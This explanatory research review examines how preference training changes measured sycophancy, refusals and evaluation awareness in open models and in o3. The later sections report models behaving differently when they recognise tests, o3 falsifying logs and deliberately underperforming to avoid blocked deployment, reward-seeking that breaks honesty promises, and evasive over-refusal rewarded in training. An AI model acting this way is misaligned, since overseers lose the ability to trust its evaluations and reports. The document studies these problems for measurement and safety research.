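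The method had worked well on a different problem in the earlier model OLMo 2, which after DPO sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri traced this to pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs cut the rate of harmful responses from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 at random reduced it only to 6.7%. Swapping the labels on the top-ranked pairs cut it to 1.7%. Unlike the sycophancy in OLMo 3, this behavior depended on a fairly small part of the data.

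Selecting preference data for sycophancy did no better than filtering against it. Blank and colleagues scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Under OLMo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring strong-over-weak pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

The same data affected other behaviors differently. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on OLMo 3's SFT data scored high on a set of sycophancy benchmarks, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Like Blank and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues found little openly sycophantic data, apart from a cluster of physics questions. But DPO on this data made four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests less often. Adding a term to the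 reward that favored refusal made refusals more common again, and a larger weight on the term had a larger effect. A safety curve could therefore change direction without any change in the prompts or the number of pairs.

### Retraining Tülu 3

Tülu 3 8B, an open model, provides a check with a different starting model, Llama 3.1. According to Geng and colleagues, its developers made the preference data by having several strong models respond to 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o score the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one.

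Blank and colleagues found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage lowered sycophancy from 11.4% to 7.0%. Starting again from the SFT model, they kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B (chosen) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected). DPO on these new pairs raised sycophancy to 27.0%, and DPO on OLMo 3's full mix raised it to 28.6%. A survey of released checkpoints would show DPO reducing sycophancy in Tülu 3 and increasing it in OLMo 3, but much of the difference comes from the source of the responses.

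This reversal does not hold for challenges that name a wrong answer. On those, Tülu 3's rate fell from 71.4% after SFT to 61.2% with the official data and 59.7% with the new pairs. Such challenges therefore change the direction of the effect for Tülu 3, though Blank and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold because the ordering of the models stays mostly the same. The new pairs more than doubled sycophancy only on challenges that leave the model to find its own wrong answer.

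### More pairs from the same teachers

Blank and colleagues also trained OLMo 3 on random subsets of the strong-over-weak pairs. The number of updates follows from the batch size.

| Pairs | Updates | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 156 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 391 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 586 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 781 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 976 | 38.1% |

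This training-amount curve comes from finished runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, so it does not compare intermediate checkpoints with final models. The increase over the SFT model is roughly proportional to the number of pairs. A study that stopped at 10,000 pairs would have found almost no effect.

The researchers fitted a power law to the curve and found a similar power law for how often the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They take this as a sign that sycophancy grows with preference learning itself. The data fit equally well with a narrower reading, that the curve shows what happens as a model learns one contrast, between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. With the labels reversed, sycophancy would fall from 12.5% to 0.6% as preference training increased, although Blank and colleagues measured only the end of that run.

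The curve also combines the effects of more data and more updates, since each additional pair adds both. A researcher could separate them by comparing ten passes through 10,000 pairs with one pass through 100,000.

It does help explain why filtering failed. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been strong-over-weak, about 65,000 strong-over-weak pairs would have remained. According to the table, that many would still produce a rate of nearly 30% on their own. Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove more than 70% of OLMo 3's preference data without reducing sycophancy, because 75,000 pairs are enough to match the official model. That holds only if all the remaining pairs are strong-over-weak. In a random 75,000 from the full mix, only about half would be.

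### Mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness data

Anthropic's early work on RLHF used separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) varied the mix in steps of 10% and trained a reward model on each mix. The reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which response people found less harmful, so it tended to favor the more harmful response rather than just ignore harmlessness. The reward model trained only on harmlessness data also did much worse than chance at predicting which response people found more helpful.

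Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tracked this effect during reinforcement learning. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, one with a reward model for helpfulness and the other with one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Both policies started from a pretrained model and used the same prompts and settings. At several points in training, they generated 256 responses to each of 64 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored the responses from 0 to 4 for harmfulness. The helpful-only policy became more harmful during training, while the other became less harmful. Unlike the reversed-label experiment, this comparison shows both curves over time.

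But the curves depend on how people define harm. When crowdworkers compared responses from the same two policies in another test, both policies did worse on harmlessness late in training. For the policy trained on both kinds of data, Bai and colleagues suspect that a change in instructions caused the decline. Workers who supplied the preference data were asked to choose the less harmful response, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". In the later comparison, workers were asked to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. A policy that had learned to give evasive answers could therefore keep improving on the automatic score while losing these comparisons.

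Adding harmlessness data doesn't have a uniform effect either. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that its safety score for one category of harmful data rose with the amount of that data and then leveled off, while other categories followed different trends. It also reports that general capabilities tended to decline.

Even preference data meant to teach the same thing can lead to very different results. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 10,000 safety prompts, with responses from different sources, and then tested them on 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave seriously harmful answers to 16% of the requests after training on pairs of its own responses ranked by a reward model, and to 56% when GPT-4o had written the chosen responses and Llama the rejected ones. For one Mistral model, the two figures were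 3% and 52%. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the choice of source made little difference to scores on standard benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own, and that the DPO loss on those pairs quickly dropped to almost zero. They think the models learned superficial differences between the two sources instead of what makes a response safe. Matching the responses for length, format or relevance did not fix a similar dataset with human-chosen responses, so it is unclear which differences are responsible. The results show that the source of the responses can change the outcome by tens of percentage points, but without a score for the models before DPO, they don't show whether any of these datasets made a model less safe.

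## Do the curves carry over from one training pipeline to another?

The available evidence gives little reason to expect a curve from one pipeline to hold in another. In open models with a released checkpoint for each training stage, preference training raised some measures of sycophancy and lowered others, and the pattern differed from model to model. Differences between tests explain part of this variation. In one case where the data and the test were the same, preference training had nearly the same effect on two starting models.

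### Three pipelines and three tests

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, after each stage of training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO for preference training, and SmolLM3 uses a related method, APO. Every checkpoint took three tests:

- The answer test (SycEval) has 500 math and 500 medical questions. When the model gets one right, the user argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of these challenges that lead the model to answer wrongly.
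- The opinion test uses the 2022 sycophancy study's questions on philosophy, politics and language research. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- The social test (ELEPHANT) uses requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An AI judge checks whether the response validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing.

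| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
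| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The score fell or stayed the same in the other five. The average change over all nine was 0.3 points. OLMo 3's score rose on every test, while SmolLM3's score did not rise on any. Tülu 3's score fell by 5.8 points on the answer test and rose by 7.2 points on the opinion test.

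The SFT models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. This ratio can understate the effect of preference training because it includes the score the pretrained model already had. For example, Tülu 3's pretrained model had 78% of the DPO model's opinion score, and its SFT model had 92%. SFT and DPO together added 19.9 points, of which DPO added 7.2, or 36%.

In OLMo 3, most of the rise in the opinion score came after preference training. DPO raised the score only from 79.6% to 81.8%, and RLVR then raised it to 93.5%. Someone who compared only the SFT and final models might credit preference training with the whole 13.9-point rise. The effect of RLVR did not carry over either, since the same stage added only 1.5 points in Tülu 3.

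Averages also hide movements in opposite directions. On the Reddit posts where the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong, OLMo 3's DPO stage raised the share of responses that validated the poster from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. The social score in the table averages four of the test's seven sub-scores, including this validation score but not the framing score. An average of all seven would have risen by 1.2 points during DPO instead of 4.0.

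Yang and colleagues also asked the models for a one-word verdict on the same posts. SmolLM3 sided with the poster against the forum 81.7% of the time after SFT and 54.2% after preference training, while Tülu 3's rate rose from 95.2% to 99.1%. Part of SmolLM3's drop came from an increase in answers with no readable verdict, from 10.9% to 17.4%, which counted as not sycophantic.

### Claims and pushback in five lineages

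Yao and colleagues distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt from abandoning an answer when the user objects, two behaviors that many tests combine. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters from five lineages (pretrained models with their descendants): OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the pretrained Llama 3.1.

For claims in the prompt, they measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the suggested one, and how much of that lead the claim removed:

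lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a pretrained model has a lead of 2 and a claim pushes it by 3. The model switches. After more training, the lead is 6 and the same claim pushes the model by 4. The model keeps its answer, although the claim influences it more than before.

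Similarly, in the real models, training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. The released models therefore switched answers less often than their pretrained versions, even though the claims pushed them at least as hard. Growing confidence alone can make the curve of answer changes fall, and it would also make the model's wrong answers harder to correct.

The pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt. For instance, they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four datasets, and the difference had the same direction in the released model as in its pretrained version in 196 of 200 cases.

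By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the released models gave up more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. The researchers excluded pretrained OLMo 2 because it stopped answering with a letter.

DPO also had opposite effects on the two models in this test. OLMo 2 gave way more often after SFT, more often still after DPO, and most often in the final model. Tülu 3 gave way most often after SFT, and DPO lowered the rate at every level of certainty. Both models were given the same questions and the same objection, so this comparison is cleaner than one between published scores from different tests. It is good evidence that even the direction of the effect can fail to carry over.

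### Following OLMo 3 from pretraining

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and wrote its first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict without offering another, or made a neutral remark. They measured how much a checkpoint gave way by subtracting the rate of changed verdicts after the neutral remark from the rate under pressure.

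When the user stated the opposite opinion, this score rose from 24 to 59 points in OLMo 3 7B within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which the developers added data containing instructions. When the user challenged the model without naming another verdict, the score rose only from −3 to 17 points, and the rise came 2,000 steps later.

OLMo 3 then splits into two pipelines, Instruct and Think. Think trains the model to reason at length before answering. On the moral stories, Instruct lowered the score for giving way to a stated opinion and Think raised it, each by about 15 points or less. On a separate set of factual claims, both pipelines raised the score, from 39 points in the pretrained model to 50 in Instruct and 68 in Think. Across 29 lineages, the typical change from the pretrained to the final model was 11 points, up or down.

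Models with similar averages can also yield to the user on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct both started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes 3 changed its verdict on this story 12% of the time after a neutral remark from the user and 94% of the time after the user stated the opposite opinion. For Llama 3.1 Instruct, the rates were 49% and 60%.

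Huang and Cai tested how well the questions on which one checkpoint gives way under pressure predict those on which another does, after accounting for answers that change without pressure. For the final Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a sibling model built on the same pretrained Llama removed only 19%. For OLMo 3 Instruct, predicting from the SFT checkpoint removed 53% and from the DPO checkpoint 92%, so DPO seems to have changed which questions the model gives way on. A nearly flat average could therefore hide a large change in individual answers.

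### The conflict over OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled OLMo 3's sycophancy, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on their answer test. Both groups tested the same released checkpoints, so the difference must come from the tests.

| | Blank and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple choice, mostly easy | Open-ended math and medicine |
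| User's challenge | Names no other answer | Names a wrong answer, sometimes with invented evidence |
| Timing | After the model answers | Half after the answer, half before the question |
| After SFT | 12.5% | 60.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 63.8% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% | 67.9% |

The higher starting level explains only a small part of the difference. A model that already gives way 60.5% of the time has less room to get worse, so odds are a fairer basis for comparison than percentage points because they allow for the starting level. In the first column, DPO multiplied the odds of giving way by 3.2. The same multiplier would have raised 60.5% to 83%, far above the 63.8% that Yang and colleagues measured.

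The wording of the challenge is a better-supported explanation. As the previous section noted, the large rise disappeared when Blank and colleagues named a wrong answer in the challenge. The SFT model's rate was already 97.5%, which left little room to rise, but the odds multiplier would still have taken it to 99.2%. Instead, the rate fell slightly after DPO and again, to 94.5%, after RLVR.

OLMo 2 behaved similarly in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. It gave way to a bare objection more often after each successive training stage, but when the user named another answer, it gave up all of its most certain answers after every stage from SFT onward. Perhaps the model needs no training beyond SFT to adopt an answer the user supplies, while DPO can still make it more likely to come up with its own wrong answer after a vague objection.

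The timing of the challenges may also contribute. Half of the challenges in the answer test come before the question, so they measure deference to a claim in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already show this deference. The published score combines both kinds of challenge.

The change during DPO also depends on the subject of the questions. OLMo 3's rate on the answer test rose from 46.9% to 53.5% for math but fell from 86.7% to 82.2% for medicine. These changes partly cancel in the overall score, which rose slightly. The published rates imply that medical questions made up about a third of the scored challenges both before and after DPO, so a shift in the mix of subjects does not explain the overall rise.

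The scores may also differ because some answers change without any pressure. Huang and Cai found that, from DPO onward, OLMo 3 Instruct tended to move away from the verdict they had given it even when the user only asked for a final answer. Suppose DPO raises the rate of changed answers from 50% to 60% under pressure, and from 10% to 30% after a neutral remark. A test that counts every change would show a 10-point rise, while one that subtracts the neutral rate would show a fall from 40 points to 30.

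Blank and colleagues had no neutral follow-up, so some of the increase they measured may be a general tendency to change answers. This explanation is less certain than the effect of wording, because the evidence for it comes from moral stories and verdicts that the model did not choose. Adding a neutral follow-up to the multiple-choice test would show whether it is correct.

On the current evidence, OLMo 3's DPO stage made the model much more likely to drop a correct answer after a vague objection, but had little overall effect when the user supplied a wrong answer. The two studies also agree that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to drop a correct answer under both kinds of challenge.

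### The starting model is a confounder

Pipelines use the same names for stages that contain different training. For example, according to Huang and Cai, SFT for the Instruct version of OLMo 3 started from a checkpoint that had already been through SFT for the Think version. The Instruct model had therefore been trained on two sets of example responses before DPO began.

SmolLM3 had a mid-training stage for reasoning between pretraining and SFT. Its sycophancy score on the answer test fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during mid-training, then rose to 53.4% during SFT. A chart without the mid-training checkpoint would make SFT appear to reduce sycophancy, although SFT more than doubled the score. The final SmolLM3 is a weighted average of the preference-trained model and another model specialized for long documents. The last change in its row of the table, from 48.0% to 42.6%, came from averaging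 the weights, without further training.

The scores for pretrained models are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues had these models continue plain text in which the label "Revised Answer:" followed the user's objection. That label suggests the answer should change, which may help explain OLMo 3's high starting score of 78.4%. Later checkpoints received an ordinary chat conversation, so the fall to 60.5% after SFT could partly reflect the change of format. It is similarly unclear how the prompt affected the zero-step model in the 2022 sycophancy study.

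An SFT model with no preference training may also have learned from models that had plenty of it. Yang and colleagues note that frontier models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data. Sycophancy that appears during SFT could therefore come from human preferences through another company's model. The researchers could not trace this influence because the developers of those models have not published their full training recipes.

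Yang and colleagues give another reason to think SFT is important. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activations that distinguishes sycophantic answers, then measured how strongly the training data activated it. The average activation was broadly similar for SFT and preference data, but SFT used about 43 times as many examples in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. They conclude that exposure to sycophantic data may be greatest during SFT.

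However, the number of openly sycophantic examples is a poor guide to their effect. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and in all three pipelines the chosen responses activated the sycophancy pattern more strongly on average. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, training on 125,000 pairs tripled how often the model gave way, even though openly sycophantic examples were rare.

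### Before and after is not a curve

A checkpoint at the end of each stage shows the stage's total effect, but not how behavior changed along the way. If Tülu 3's score fell by 5.8 points during DPO, it might have fallen steadily, or risen in the first half and then dropped below its starting point in the second. A developer who stopped halfway would get a very different model in each case.

More checkpoints help here only if they come from preference training. Huang and Cai cover pretraining and some SFT runs densely, but for preference training they report only the DPO checkpoint of each pipeline. They also caution that data, objectives, training length and model size change together, so their results can show where in the training sequence a change occurs but not what caused it.

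The four OLMo 3 scores, taken in stage order, don't form a curve over training amount either, because the stages use different kinds of training. Moving from SFT to DPO changes the data and the learning objective, and RLVR uses no preference judgments.

Small changes are uncertain as well. On the answer test, OLMo 3 scored 60.5% ± 1.9 before DPO and 63.8% ± 2.0 after, so the 95% intervals overlap slightly. These intervals leave out the variation between training runs, which can be several points. With only one run per pipeline, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two pipelines might disappear if the training were repeated.

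### What would have to match

At least five things would need to be similar in the two pipelines for a curve to transfer. The table gives a reason for each. Unless otherwise noted, all the rates from Blank and colleagues are for challenges that don't name an alternative answer.

| What has to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Starting model | On the opinion test of Yang and colleagues, SmolLM3 began preference training at 91.8%, with little room to rise, and OLMo 3 at 79.6% |
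| Reward model or preference data | DPO lowered Tülu 3's rate with its own data and raised it with OLMo 3's (Blank and colleagues) |
| Training method | On OLMo 3's data, DPO raised the rate more than twice as much as imitating only the chosen responses did (Blank and colleagues) |
| Training prompts | With the same two models writing the responses, the odds of giving way rose 4.3 times on OLMo 3's prompts and 2.9 times on Tülu 3's (Blank and colleagues) |
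| Test | OLMo 3's DPO stage raised the rate sharply, but not when the user named a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) |

The evidence on training prompts is the weakest, because the two runs also had different starting models and numbers of pairs. Even with all five matched, the researcher would need a comparable measure of the amount of training, since a step can change one policy much more than another.

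The best evidence that an effect can transfer comes from Blank and colleagues, who trained Tülu 3 on OLMo 3's preference data. When a challenge named no other answer, training on this data multiplied the model's odds of giving way by 3.2 in OLMo 3 and by 3.1 in Tülu 3. When a challenge named a wrong answer, the rate of giving way fell slightly in OLMo 3 and from 71.4% to 60.8% in Tülu 3.

The two models are similar in size and began with similar rates on the first kind of challenge, so this was a favorable case for transfer. The comparison also covers only the end points. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on subsets of 10,000 to 125,000 pairs but did not do the same for Tülu 3. Running that series on Tülu 3 would test whether the shape of the curve transfers as well.

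## Does the curve track the behavior, or the model's recognition of tests?

The measured rate of an unwanted behavior can fall with more preference training because the model behaves better, or because it recognizes more of the test questions as tests and responds to those differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In open models, its measured effect on average refusal rates is small so far. But most studies count how often a model writes that it may be under test, which misses any recognition it doesn't write down.

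### A falling score with unchanged conduct

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of the requests it takes to be real and to 10% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes a share s of the test questions, then

test score = s · 10% + (1 − s) · 40%

| Share of test questions recognized | Harmful answers on the test | Harmful answers to real users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 40% |
| 30% | 31% | 40% |
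| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 70% | 19% | 40% |

If the share of tests the model recognizes rises during training, the test score falls by almost half while real users see no change. Recognizing tests can also raise the score. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when real-world consequences seem absent. If this model gave harmful answers to 60% of recognized tests, the same increase in recognition would raise its score from 42% to 54%.

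The distortion equals the change in the share of tests the model recognizes, multiplied by the difference in its behavior between recognized and unrecognized tests, so it is large only when both are large.

### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model. Version 3.1 was nearly twice as likely as version 3 to write in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The two versions share a pretrained model and SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, but version 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR.

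Other researchers then traced these mentions through the released checkpoints. They used 444 prompts, with 100 each from the safety benchmarks Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm. The prompts include harmful requests, attempts to get around safety training, and instructions for an AI agent to misuse its tools. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, and an AI judge flagged reasoning in which the model considered that it might be undergoing an evaluation.

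At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the readable reasoning contained such a mention. The rate was much higher during SFT, though it fell slightly as SFT went on. It dropped sharply at the DPO checkpoint, then rose again during RLVR. Between steps 50 and 2,300 of RLVR, it increased about 1.5-fold on average across the five benchmarks and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress.

The researchers compared the training responses to 6,735 safety prompts that SFT and DPO shared. They found mentions of a possible test in 21% of the SFT responses, 8% of DPO's chosen responses and 1.6% of its rejected ones. They suggest that DPO lowered the model's rate of such mentions because its chosen responses contained fewer of them than the SFT data. But the contrast between chosen and rejected responses should multiply the odds of a mention by about five at t = 1, according to the earlier formula for two teachers.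 The drop is therefore still unexplained, and it may not be a general effect of OLMo 3's DPO stage.

Two later studies did not find the same drop. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave OLMo 3 checkpoints 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and sampled three responses to each. An AI judge gave these percentages of responses a score above zero for awareness:

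| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The other study, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), used the safety benchmarks SorryBench and StrongREJECT. In the 32-billion-parameter model, mentions of being evaluated were about equally common after SFT and DPO, and much more common after RLVR.

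All three studies found that RLVR increased mentions of being tested in the 32-billion-parameter model. The effect of DPO varied with the prompts and the judge, so the studies don't establish whether preference training increases or decreases these mentions. OLMo 3 also has only one released DPO checkpoint, which isn't enough to show how awareness changes with the amount of preference training.

The results also depend on what counts as a mention. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increase that Heidari and colleagues found was entirely in the judge's lowest category, "weak or ambiguous". Clearer signs of awareness fell from 16 of 3,000 responses in the pretrained model to 4 in the final one. Some of the passages flagged in the tracing study only raised the possibility that a user was testing the AI's limits, which a real user could also do.

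### The effect on refusals

Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that models mentioned being tested in roughly 3% to 6% of responses, and that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses than in the others. Even if the whole difference were causal, a rise in mentions from 3% to 6% would increase the average refusal rate by at most about half a percentage point, so openly mentioned awareness at these rates cannot explain a large change in a safety curve.

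Some of the difference may not be causal, because a blatantly harmful prompt can make a model both suspect a test and refuse. The tracing study controlled for this by comparing responses to the same Fortress question with and without a mention of being tested. The gap in refusals varied widely between checkpoints and seemed to grow during RLVR, while SFT had no clear effect. The researchers doubt that the results apply to current frontier models, whose training differs considerably from OLMo's.

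Experiments that change the model directly suggest that the written mention of a test has little effect. Feng and colleagues identified the neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other reasoning. They then fixed those neurons at their average activity for the other reasoning, which almost eliminated mentions of tests and reduced refusals.

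Refusals fell even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. The researchers attribute only 4% to 10% of the overall decrease in refusals to the model mentioning tests less often. They attribute about half to the neurons' direct effect on refusal, and the rest to awareness of tests that the model didn't write down or to other internal changes.

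Evidence from other models is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, and other work in which this had at most a small effect on open reasoning models' answers. The kind of test may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes recognizing capability tests from recognizing safety tests, and warns that the total rate of test recognition can change while the rate for safety tests stays the same.

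### Reasoning about tests and rewards in o3

Larger changes appeared in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), examined checkpoints from part of o3's capability-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over this period, the share of responses on alignment tests that explicitly recognized an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 was not being trained on such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

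They also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. In one example, the model had to record measurements and speculated that its score might depend on certain keywords. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. It also increased on a test where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

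In a test of deliberate underperformance, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased over training when it was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would. The model also did not get significantly better at telling real conversations from tests when asked, so training may have changed how often it considered whether it was being tested more than its ability to tell.

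More recognition did not bring the falling score of the worked example. On many alignment tests, misaligned actions stayed common or became more so as metagaming increased. The pattern then changed between the late checkpoint and the released o3:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

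The log test looks like a success on both measures, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet say whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. The number of times the model mentions oversight would fall in either case, so it is an unreliable measure of awareness.

Changes in vocabulary can also distort a count. Over training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual review, so a search for words like "test" or "evaluation" could have missed much of the change.

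Measurements inside the network don't answer the question either. Heidari and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models, the probe beat chance at its best layer. But its score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Either the models often recognize tests without mentioning them, or the probe partly measures something else, such as the style of the prompts.

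### Correcting for recognition

One proposed correction is to suppress the model's internal awareness of being tested and repeat the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes Anthropic's use of this approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behavior. This could mean that the model had behaved better because it recognized the tests. But the QwQ-32B experiment suggests that the intervention may also have weakened good behavior directly.

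To reduce that side effect, Feng and colleagues fixed the same neurons but preserved the part of their output along an internal direction associated with refusal. Mentions stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals returned. These results may not carry over to other models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that steering o3 along a test-versus-deployment direction had mixed effects, and on some tests steering in either direction removed misaligned actions.

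Changing the prompt is simpler. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness in its scenarios, even in capable models. Aranguri's *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* detects awareness that a model rarely voices by measuring the probability the model assigns to voicing it. This takes fewer samples than waiting for the model to do so.

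In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking without counting mentions. They fine-tuned two copies of an o3 checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

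At an early checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, while the other copy broke it 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that the model's behavior on this task depended much more at the late checkpoint on what it had learned about what the grader rewards.

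When the researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party, it identified the right party every time on short coding tasks. But the method has side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The method measures sensitivity to graders, which is related to recognizing a test but not the same.

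### Refusals and answer formats

Simpler changes, such as more frequent refusals, can produce the same false improvement. Suppose a model stereotypes in 40% of its answers when it doesn't refuse, and a benchmark counts refusals as unbiased. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 50% during training, the measured stereotyping rate falls from 36% to 20%, although the remaining answers are as biased as before.

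*Silenced Biases* (2025) warns that refusals and answers such as "cannot determine" can make a model look fair on question-answering benchmarks. This can happen on BBQ, which Ganguli and colleagues used. "Cannot tell" is the correct answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions, so a model that declines to answer more often will score better on them even if its associations haven't changed.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested how automatic bias measures handle refusals. Their prompts described American or North Korean people with mental health conditions. In one set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. On a lexicon of biased terms, responses about North Koreans averaged 2.16 times the score of those about Americans without refusals, and 1.95 times with them. Including refusals therefore made the model's treatment of the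 group it refused more often appear less biased.

Small technical choices also changed the results. In a second set of prompts, the refusal filter at first missed 20 refusals because the model wrote "can't" with a curved apostrophe. Fixing this raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76. Another lexicon seemed to detect the unequal refusals, but only because it listed the word "can" as offensive. If a model's punctuation or stock phrases change during training, a filter like this could produce a trend even if the underlying behavior stays the same.

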